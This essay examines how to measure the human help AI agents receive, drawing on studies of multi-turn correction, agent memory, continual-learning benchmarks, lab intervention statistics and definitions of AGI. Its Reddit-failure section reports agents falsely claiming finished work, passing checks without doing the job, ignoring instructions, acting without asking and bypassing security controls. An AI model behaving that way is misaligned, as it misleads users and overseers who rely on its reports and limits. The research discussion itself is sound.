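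A long conversation can itself make a model perform worse. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) found that models did 39% worse on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. The models tended to make assumptions early and then rely on them too heavily. The programmer may therefore do better to add the missing detail to her original request and start a new conversation than to send a fifth correction.

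Models can learn to make better use of being told they are wrong. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained models on conversations in which every wrong answer received only a message such as "Let's try again". This improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14% without reducing accuracy on the first answer. The person gives the trained model no more information than an untrained one, so the extra successes come from the model.

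The way a model sets out its reasoning also affects how often it corrects its errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a checker reported only that a solution was wrong, and models corrected it more often if they had written it as a series of separate steps. They looked for the step where the error began, and the scaffold restarted them from the last step before it. A human corrector would often have located the error for them.

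### How much of the solution does an agent need?

Another way to measure help is to give an agent more and more of a solution until it succeeds. In his 2024 talk, Kambhampati said that more specific advice takes more work from the adviser and leaves less for the model. His example was four sets of advice on stacking blocks. The most general applied to any planning problem, and the most specific applied only to blocks that had to end up in alphabetical order.

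Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, did something similar with scientific agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model. They ran the agents 15 times on each task and saved records of successful and failed runs. They then started new runs partway through one of these records, so that the agent saw the earlier reasoning, actions and results as if they were its own. Some agents received only the first one or two steps, while others received all but the last one or two.

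On tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a program to predict a material's properties, agents given one or two steps from a successful run succeeded more often than agents that started from nothing. The opening steps of a failed run had little effect. These agents could do most of the work once they had a good start.

A good start didn't help, however, when agents had to identify an unknown molecule from its spectra, work out which metals were in a solution or plan how to synthesise a compound. Their success rates rose only when they received nearly all of a successful run, with one or two steps left. On the molecule and metal tasks, the chance of an agent succeeding on every run fell below 5% within four to six runs, and a good start barely changed this.

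A scientist who guides such an agent through all but the last step has done most of the work, even if the agent names the molecule. She may not realise how much she has contributed, because each hint could seem small at the time. But the saved records came from agents, so some runs had reached the answer without hints. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how much help an agent typically needs on these tasks than to what it can occasionally do alone.

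## Does a correction carry over to the next problem?

Suppose a programmer tells a billing agent that a faulty date function broke the company's invoices, and the same function later causes errors in its reminder letters. If the agent checks the function without being told, her correction has helped with both problems. If she has to explain the fault again, the agent depends on her as much as it did before.

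Suppose two systems each need four hints to solve a first problem, and then get three more problems of the same kind:

| Hints needed | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| System D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Anyone who saw only the first problem would rate C and D equally, because both needed help. But only D learned from it. If similar problems keep coming, C will need four hints each time, while D may need no more.

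But D's later problems might just have been easier. To check, the user can rerun them, wiping D's memory before each one, and count the hints again. If D then needs 4, 3 and 2 hints, or nine in total instead of three, its memory saved it six hints.

### Where a system can keep a correction

| Where it is | How long it lasts | How it gets lost | Who puts it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Until the session ends | A new session starts without it, or a summary of a long session leaves it out | Nobody needs to |
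| A memory file | Across sessions | The agent doesn't look it up, ignores it or follows it after it has gone out of date | The agent, memory software or a person |
| The standing instructions or scaffold | For every task that uses them | Somebody rewrites them | Usually a person, though some agents edit their own |
| The model's weights (its trained parameters) | As long as the model stays in use | Later training overwrites it, or a new model replaces the old one | Usually the developer |

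A memory file works well for a single fact. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test project with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Agents in a new session chose the wrong module in all five runs without a record of the decision, and in none of the five runs with it. Without the record, a stronger model did no better than a weaker one, because neither could infer the team's decision by reasoning.

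Corrections about how to work are harder to keep, because the agent has to follow them while doing another task. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that one user gave coding agents over about two months, such as requests to delete temporary files. They then gave six models new tasks to which the same preferences applied. The models followed 32% of the preferences without a reminder and 55% when given the full list. With Mem0, a memory tool that retrieves past corrections relevant to the task, they followed 42.5%. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it.

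The models did best, at 70%, when each rule specified where it applied and software checked the work against the rule. Zhou and colleagues built a system that turns a user's corrections into such rules and checks. To test it, they had simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks, then froze the agents' memories and gave them new tasks with no further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one user preference in 100% of its responses without memory, 93% with Mem0 and 39% with the new system.

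Scores on the tasks barely changed, so the agents had mostly learned how their users wanted the work done. In a separate coding test, where the feedback was about faults in the work, the quality of Sol's first submission on new tasks rose only from 37.0 to 38.6. The scales differ, but this result is much weaker evidence that a correction makes an agent better at the next problem.

Memory can also preserve a mistake. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved users' claims in their notes and later relied on them. One agent's failure rate on later tasks in the same field fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took a claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user had the agent edit its notes. Someone who corrects an agent may therefore need to check its notes as well as its reply.

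### Putting the lesson into the weights

Retraining a whole model is expensive and can damage its other abilities. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) instead used adapters, small sets of extra parameters that leave the original model unchanged. After a failure, their agent reviewed its own work, wrote up to 24 short examples of what it should have done and trained an adapter on them. Training one took about a minute and a half on a single processor. When the agent later failed a similar task, software could load the matching adapter for another try.

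The agent was given three more occasions to solve each of 185 tasks it had failed, with up to two attempts per occasion. With adapters, it solved 52 tasks on the first occasion and 35 of those (67%) on both later ones. An agent that only retried solved 42 on the first occasion and 18 of those (43%) on both later ones. The adapters made corrections more likely to last, but in both conditions the agent still failed most of the 185 tasks on the first occasion.

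Some lessons also helped with new tasks. Adapters learned from 28 easy GAIA tasks raised the agent's success rate on 86 harder tasks from 41% to 51%. Two ordinary attempts at each harder task would have reached 43%, so most of the gain seems to come from the lessons.

However, this agent differs slightly from system D because it always tries a task without an adapter first and loads one only after it fails. It may therefore repeat an old mistake before it uses the lesson, and a checker or a person has to notice the mistake. Instead of four hints, it might need only one rejection without a hint, but it would still need that rejection unless it could detect the failure itself. Adapters also work only with their own model, whereas a new model can read an old memory file.

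### Can a model learn on the job?

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that this kind of learning is the main thing current models lack. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model may start better than the average person at a task, but months of feedback don't improve it the way they would improve a person.

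Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one. Patel doubts anyone would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became, because much of the skill is hard to put into words.

Patel based this on over a hundred hours of trying to get models to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its later suggestions in the same session improved, but none of this carried over to the next session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises long sessions to save space. It often undid an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary had left out the reason for it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the same problem in coding agents, which forget a project's conventions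 between sessions and repeat known mistakes.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, calls the problem a "Skill Issue" and says the limits exist only for people who don't fully use the technology. The memory experiments show that better tools help, but Zhou and colleagues' agents broke 45% of the preferences even when given every rule, so how people use memory isn't the only problem.

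The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied below the essay that further training could resemble human learning more than Patel thinks. People at work notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, could do much the same. Greenblatt thinks current models are worse than people at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Both could improve gradually, and he suspects that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) would already solve Patel's podcasting problems. He also thinks models could plausibly learn on the job by making better use of the conversation itself.

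Greenblatt added that something other than learning held agents back on most useful tasks, since in 2025 they couldn't match a software engineer given three hours. That part of his reply is out of date, because agents now complete much longer tasks. As agents start out more capable, it matters more whether they improve over time.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, describes developers retraining their models every week, and eventually every day, on data that includes real work. One of its writers also replied to Patel, giving even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028 because AI systems that write code would speed up the research. Their disagreement is mostly about how soon it will happen. Frequent retraining would preserve many corrections, but the developer would choose which ones to keep.

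In a follow-up in the Dwarkesh Podcast that December, Patel predicted that developers would soon release something that partly worked, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, a repost of that essay, adds an argument based on developers paying for special training in skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel reasons that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that artificial general intelligence isn't close if they won't. This seems too strong, because training a skill once gives it to every copy of the model, which could be worth paying for even if each copy could eventually learn it at work.

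### Measuring improvement over a sequence of tasks

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents get better as they go. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, used the same control as the memory wipe for system D. They ran each system through a series of related problems with its history intact and compared its score with what it achieved when it met each problem afresh. They then divided the gain by the room for improvement:

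normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and scores higher the fewer searches it makes. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

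The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, had an average normalised gain of 25.4%. Memory tools mostly did worse. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. Mem0 gained 20.2% with the same model, about the same as the 20.1% from keeping the plain history. Agents often kept early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong.

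These results give some support to the view that long context is the best tool available now, though even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. With GPT-5.4, almost all the gain from plain history came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and little of it remained when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that updates its weights, and their sequences contained only tens of problems, so their results can't show how months of work would affect performance.

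*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over longer sequences. Agents worked through 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and healthcare, in an order meant to let earlier tasks help with later ones. They received feedback after each task and could save what they learned as written skills. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, they did better than agents that started each task afresh.

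Written skills added little beyond what agents gained from keeping their history and feedback. For two models in three fields, the average score was about 0.47 when agents started afresh, 0.57 when they kept their history and feedback, and 0.57 when they also maintained a skill library. Skills helped more with fixed procedures and strict output formats, while plain history was often better for open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models in the study, saved more skills than the stronger models but reused them less, so the number of skills an agent saves is a poor measure of its learning.

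*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments, and an agent had to pass one assignment to reach the next. In one run, agents could submit each assignment only once. In another, agents that failed were told which broad category of requirements they had missed and could submit again. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the assignments in the first run and 47.7% in the second. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

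Most of that could come from help with the current assignment rather than learning that carries over to the next, since a second submission alone can turn a failure into a pass. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that measuring what agents carry from task to task would require a matched run with their memories reset. With feedback, Opus 5 completed all five levels in only 23% of the tasks, but a low score at the fifth level doesn't show that an agent failed to learn, because one failure ended a task and the later assignments had more requirements.

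### Counting hints, as psychologists do

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with children. An ordinary test is static, which means it records what a child can do alone on the day. Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, distinguished this from what the child can do with help, and called the gap the zone of proximal development. Two children may fail the same problem alone, but one may solve it after a single hint while the other needs six.

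Dynamic assessment tries to measure this gap by teaching during the test. In *Dynamic Assessment Model for Academic and Language Contexts* (Bender, 2024), the tester looks at how many prompts and how much support a child needs, and whether the child retains the lesson and can apply it elsewhere.

The American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown turned this into a standard procedure, the graduated-prompt method. The tester has a fixed list of hints that run from vague to specific, and the last one more or less gives the solution. After each failure, the child gets the next hint, and the score is the number of hints needed. The tester then presents new problems and counts the hints again. Some of these problems use the same rule in a slightly different form (near transfer), and others require the child to adapt it to something less familiar (far transfer).

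For the billing agent, a near problem might be a reminder program that also mishandles 31 January. A far one might be a payroll program that assumes every day has 24 hours and goes wrong when the clocks change. The symptoms differ, but both programs treat a unit of time as fixed when it isn't.

Campione and Brown found that children with similar static scores could differ in how many hints they needed and how far they could transfer what they had learned. These measures, especially transfer, helped predict how much a child would later improve, beyond what the static scores predicted. Still, children with high static scores tended to need fewer hints. Resing (2013) cautions that not every form of dynamic testing gives teachers more useful information than a standard test.

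The method would need some changes for an AI system. Unlike a child, an AI system may retain nothing from one problem to the next, depending on its set-up. The tester would have to state whether the later problems come in the same conversation, in a new session with a memory file, or in a new session without one, and ideally try all three.

Each hint also gives the system another attempt, so it might solve a problem on its third try for reasons unrelated to the two hints, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the graph-colouring problems. To find out how many successes needed the hints, the tester can run the same problems with the same number of attempts, but respond to wrong answers only by saying they are wrong. Because the number of successes can vary by chance, the tester should also repeat the whole sequence from the same starting point.

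The list of hints is a harder problem. Campione and Brown's method assumes that each hint gives away more than the one before. That may be true for children but not for a model that fails to use an obvious clue but uses an obscure one. A fixed list may also underestimate how much a learner could gain from a good teacher. In a comparison of methods, children whose tester adapted the teaching to them did better on a transfer task than children who had received graduated prompts, and extra training time didn't explain the difference.

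## How much human help do current systems get in practice?

Outside experiments, nobody gives agents hints from a fixed list, but OpenAI has begun to count how often its staff step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers work that its researchers gave to coding agents from January to July. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

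That is a share of the successes, not of all the tasks. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to agents, 60 succeed, and 33 of those 60 involved an intervention. A company could truthfully report either that the agents succeeded on 60% of the tasks or that they succeeded alone on 27%.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
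|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The other 54% of the shorter tasks in October presumably include some that succeeded with help as well as some that failed.

These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the agents. For the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only the tasks whose real outcome this classifier could establish. That could make the agents look better than they are, because subtle mistakes are harder to establish than crashes and so more likely to be left out. It could also make them look worse by leaving out successes that nobody recorded.

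The human working times are estimates too. In *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a study of its customers, OpenAI had a model estimate them from records of the work. About a quarter of the individual users sampled had made at least one request that the model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI calls such estimates directional rather than exact, and they cover the work people asked for, whether or not it was completed.

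The number of interventions only roughly measures how much help the agents needed, because typing in a password counts the same as supplying a worked-out solution. A researcher may also have stepped in to save time on a task the agent would have finished anyway.

Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method between the September and November reports, so a difference between their figures doesn't establish a trend. The rise from March to October should be unaffected, since the figures for both months come from the November report.

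### Did the agents improve, or did the work change?

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what its researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

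Suppose a research group delegates only monitoring and inference code, and its agents never improve. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where agents did notably more monitoring and technical help in August than in January. But researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. Grouping the tasks by human working time only partly solves this, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

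Broader categories of work show similar differences. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded alone on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure from August to October. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so someone still has to read it. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far below the time horizons of the best models on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

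The intervention figures also leave out what people contribute before they hand over a task. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training said every idea they considered central came from people.

For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

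An agent that needs help can still be useful. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the average number of times its own staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude did the classifying here too, and the staff may have changed what they asked for.

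Customers' supervision of Claude Code varies with their experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

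Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. They may also take on harder work. In either case, the rate per turn understates how often sessions are interrupted. If each turn had an independent 9% chance of interruption, a ten-turn session would have a 61% chance of at least one. At 5% per turn, the chance would be 40%.

Users interrupt Claude for many reasons other than a wrong answer. In 32% of all interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had what they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

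Claude also stopped to consult people, more often than they interrupted it, so counting only interruptions would miss more than half of these exchanges. The most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, and the person who chooses may settle the hardest part of the task. Claude also asked for diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarification of a vague request (13%), passwords or access (12%) and approval (11%).

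Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is some evidence that it can tell when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. That may be right, but turn length is weak evidence for it, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and a person who stops an agent after ten minutes doesn't find out whether the next hour would have gone well.

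Anthropic also looked at software other companies built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions agents took with tools. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, possibly because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. These are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But a company might review the finished work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

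### Mistakes that nobody corrects

People can correct only the mistakes they notice, so a low number of interventions may mean that an agent did well or that its user missed something. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what people complain about after they delegate work. One user, for example, complained that checking nearly everything an agent did took several times longer than doing the job alone.

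The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of those posts. The researchers left out cases where an agent simply couldn't solve the problem and kept those where it handled the job in a way its user didn't expect.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
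| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it hadn't taken | 10.3% |
| Stopped before the task was complete | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Passed the check without doing the job | 1.9% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

A false report of finished work is especially awkward for users, who often rely on the agent's report to decide whether to step in. One agent said it had updated 15 files when it had changed only 14. A programmer who trusted that report would have had no reason to intervene, and the session would have looked like an autonomous success.

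These shares don't measure how common each failure is. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and they may find agents that ask too often less interesting to write about than agents that ask too rarely. Mittal and colleagues found practically no correlation between the Reddit counts and a survey of 73 experienced users.

Each person in the survey read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. Of the 17 people asked about agents that give in to the user despite contrary evidence, 15 had seen this. Thirteen of 17 had seen agents show unjustified confidence. Only four of 17 had caught an agent passing a check without doing the job, and five of 17 had caught one bypassing a security control.

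The last two may be rare, or people may seldom notice them. The survey somewhat supports the second explanation, since users rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. People who had never experienced a failure also thought it would be harder to notice than people who had experienced it did. Only 14 to 17 people answered each question, so the individual rates are imprecise.

### Help the user may not see

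Sometimes people other than the user help. Meta has been testing a "human concierge" for Muse, its personal agent, which can phone American businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes. When Muse can't complete a call, it can pass the request to a contractor, who makes the call instead. Shivam describes the test in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, based on internal posts that Reuters had seen. Meta had turned the feature on for half of its employees.

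The contractor does the job herself instead of just correcting the agent. To the user, the result may look the same as if Muse had booked the appointment. The user gave one instruction and got what they wanted, so a count of the user's interventions would be zero, even though the attempt wasn't autonomous.

According to a Meta vice-president, the human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time in tests, a higher rate than the AI achieved alone. One employee reported that an insurance company kept hanging up once it recognised an automated caller, so part of the difference may not reflect Muse's ability to handle the conversation. A spokesperson said Meta would release the feature only with the proper disclosures.

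Google used human callers in a similar way for Duplex, an earlier system that booked restaurants by phone. In 2019, Google said about a quarter of the calls began with a person. Of those that began with the AI, 15% needed a person to step in. People therefore took part in about 36% of the calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15). Someone who heard only the 15% figure would think the system worked alone much more often than it did.

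Perplexity, an AI search company, acknowledged "human oversight providing occasional support" for its shopping agent but didn't say how often people stepped in. OpenAI's Operator hands control back to the user when it gets stuck, which is less convenient but lets the user know that the agent needed help.

### Six days without help

The OpenAI figures cover tasks that take people hours and that researchers could describe well enough to delegate. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on longer, less clearly defined work. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use to try to answer them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises the results.

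The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows a real study without seeing it. The answers weren't in the model's training data or online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and produced a paper for each question, but the original authors rejected both.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had used AI reviewers to criticise their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, and they kept going in directions that weren't working. In a retry loop, this is equivalent to the check working reasonably well but the next attempt being too similar to the last.

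Both agents also judged poorly when to change direction. They dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day, then stayed with weak directions too long, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the remaining five days. They also gave up too early on some ideas that the reviewers thought impressive, rejecting them after tests on poor or synthetic data.

More time or money probably wouldn't have helped. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent, even though the researchers had encouraged the agents to use it. The agents also didn't follow instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the papers could be.

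Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they committed to a view early and then couldn't make use of criticism. If the agents committed too early, a person might be able to help by telling them to drop their current approach, but if they lacked creativity, the person would need to supply an idea. The experiment didn't test either kind of help.

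Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers acknowledge that they are known sceptics of rapid AI self-improvement, which could have influenced their choices, and say they recruited collaborators with other views. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. One reader commented that the test measured the scaffold as well as the model, since a scaffold can decide when an agent should stop exploring or ask for a review. The same model might have done better with a better scaffold.

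### Who did what in mathematics?

Mathematicians have described some of their exchanges with AI systems in more detail. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson blogged about a paper he wrote with Freek Witteveen on QMA, a class of problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check. They needed to know how close to 1 the largest eigenvalue of a matrix could stay as a parameter changed, so Aaronson asked GPT-5.

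GPT-5's first answer was stated confidently but wrong. Aaronson told it how he knew the answer was wrong, and it tried again. After a few rounds, within half an hour, it suggested studying a different function of the matrix, which was much easier to analyse and contained the information they needed. Aaronson and his co-author could verify that this worked. He thought they would probably have solved the problem in a week or two without GPT-5.

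Aaronson rejected the wrong answers, explained the mistakes and decided when to stop, so GPT-5 didn't work alone. But he didn't know the answer while correcting GPT-5, so he can't have led it to the answer as Clever Hans's questioners led the horse. His explanations may still have ruled out many bad approaches. He summarised the exchange instead of reproducing it, so readers can't judge how much each correction helped.

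Donald Knuth's 2026 note *Claude's Cycles* describes a different kind of help. Knuth had been working on a network with m³ points and three one-way links from each point. He wanted a general way to divide all the links into three closed tours, each visiting every point once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote and ran programs to test its ideas. The model found a construction for odd m after 31 explorations, in about an hour.

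Claude's own programs exposed most of the failures. Claude needed Stappers to restart it when it stopped because of errors and to remind it repeatedly to record its progress, but Knuth doesn't describe any mathematical hints. Stappers tested the construction Claude found on odd values up to 101, and Knuth proved that it always works. Claude hadn't found a construction for even values when Stappers ended the search.

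First Proof tried to define in advance what would count as working alone. In the first round, a solution counted as an AI system's own only if no person had supplied mathematical ideas or helped to identify the core of the problem. OpenAI's process included suggested strategies and expert feedback, so it would be hard to defend under that rule, though some of its proofs may have needed no help.

Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia autonomously solved six of the same ten problems. The count follows the majority view of the experts the company consulted, who disagreed about one of the six. A difference between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores would therefore reflect the amount of human help as well as the quality of the models.

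Google DeepMind has also proposed a way of grading mathematical results that involve AI. One grade describes autonomy, distinguishing work done mainly by people, collaborations in which both sides made essential contributions, and work done essentially by the AI alone. A separate grade describes significance, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. Because the grades are separate, the amount of human help doesn't affect how significant a result is judged to be.

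The proposal also includes a "human-AI interaction card" that records the important prompts and outputs. The card is more informative than the autonomy grade, because a grade of "collaboration" could describe both Aaronson's half-hour exchange and a project in which a person guided nearly every step.

| Case | Who rejected wrong attempts | Hints from people | Restarts | Who chose the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
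| GPT-5 on the quantum proof | Aaronson | Why the answers were wrong | None reported | Aaronson and Witteveen |
| Claude on Knuth's problem | Mostly Claude, using test programs | None reported on the mathematics | Stappers, after errors | Stappers and Knuth |
| OpenAI's model on First Proof | Experts, for some proofs | Strategies to retry, requests to expand proofs | Staff prompted further attempts | Staff, for some problems |
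| Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems | Aletheia, then experts | None for the results graded autonomous | None reported | Experts |

The table can't show how often each system would succeed again with the same help. Aaronson and Knuth each described a success that seemed worth writing about, and neither gave a success rate. An interaction card can't show this rate either if it covers only one result and leaves out the problems the system failed to solve.

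## Does success after repeated help count as general intelligence?

GPT-5 found the function Aaronson needed only after he had explained several times why its answers were wrong. People who agree on what happened could still disagree about whether it is evidence of general intelligence, because researchers define the term differently. Under some definitions, needing corrections counts heavily against a system, while under others it makes no difference or matters only if the system needs the same correction again.

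### Six definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a score:

score = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ).

V(μ) is the agent's average total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments, which have a smaller K, get more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general way to find K.

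An agent that succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a pass-or-fail task earns 60% of the reward on average, so unreliability lowers its score but doesn't disqualify it. A person who rejects wrong answers is part of the agent's environment. Legg and Hutter favour tests in which a tester responds to each attempt before setting the next problem. But they see intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows, so an intelligent agent should need little of this feedback.

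François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, argued in 2019 that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. On this view, hints count as experience, so a system that learns a procedure from one hint is more intelligent than one that needs four, even if they end up equally skilled.

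In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He has also written that AGI should be able to "stand on its own two feet", whereas language models were so unpredictable that people should usually stay involved. Because he compares systems with people, a system that needed some correction could still qualify if it needed no more than a person would.

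In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of general intelligence instead of a single threshold. A "Competent" general system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

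*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not the process it uses. They rate autonomy separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits them for stating exactly what role autonomy plays. Under their scheme, a system that needs corrections gets a lower autonomy rating but can keep a high performance rating. However, an evaluator has to base the performance score on some set of attempts, and if a person corrected those attempts, the score partly reflects that person's work.

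OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could do all of this work, but only with frequent corrections, would not qualify. OpenAI didn't specify how many corrections would be too many.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories.

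Autonomy is not one of the ten abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Recursive AI", for systems that could do all of AI research without human input. But two of their tests involve feedback. In one, a system must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on whether each answer was right, so being told an answer is wrong is part of the test. In the other, it must remember a person's corrections and apply them "consistently and unprompted over time", so needing the same correction twice counts against it. It is less clear how much explanation a system may receive during a single task.

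Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is loading huge amounts of text into a model's context because it has no long-term memory. A programmer who explains the same date bug to a model every month is also making up for its lack of long-term memory, but with her own abilities rather than the model's.

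### The exchange in *Nature*

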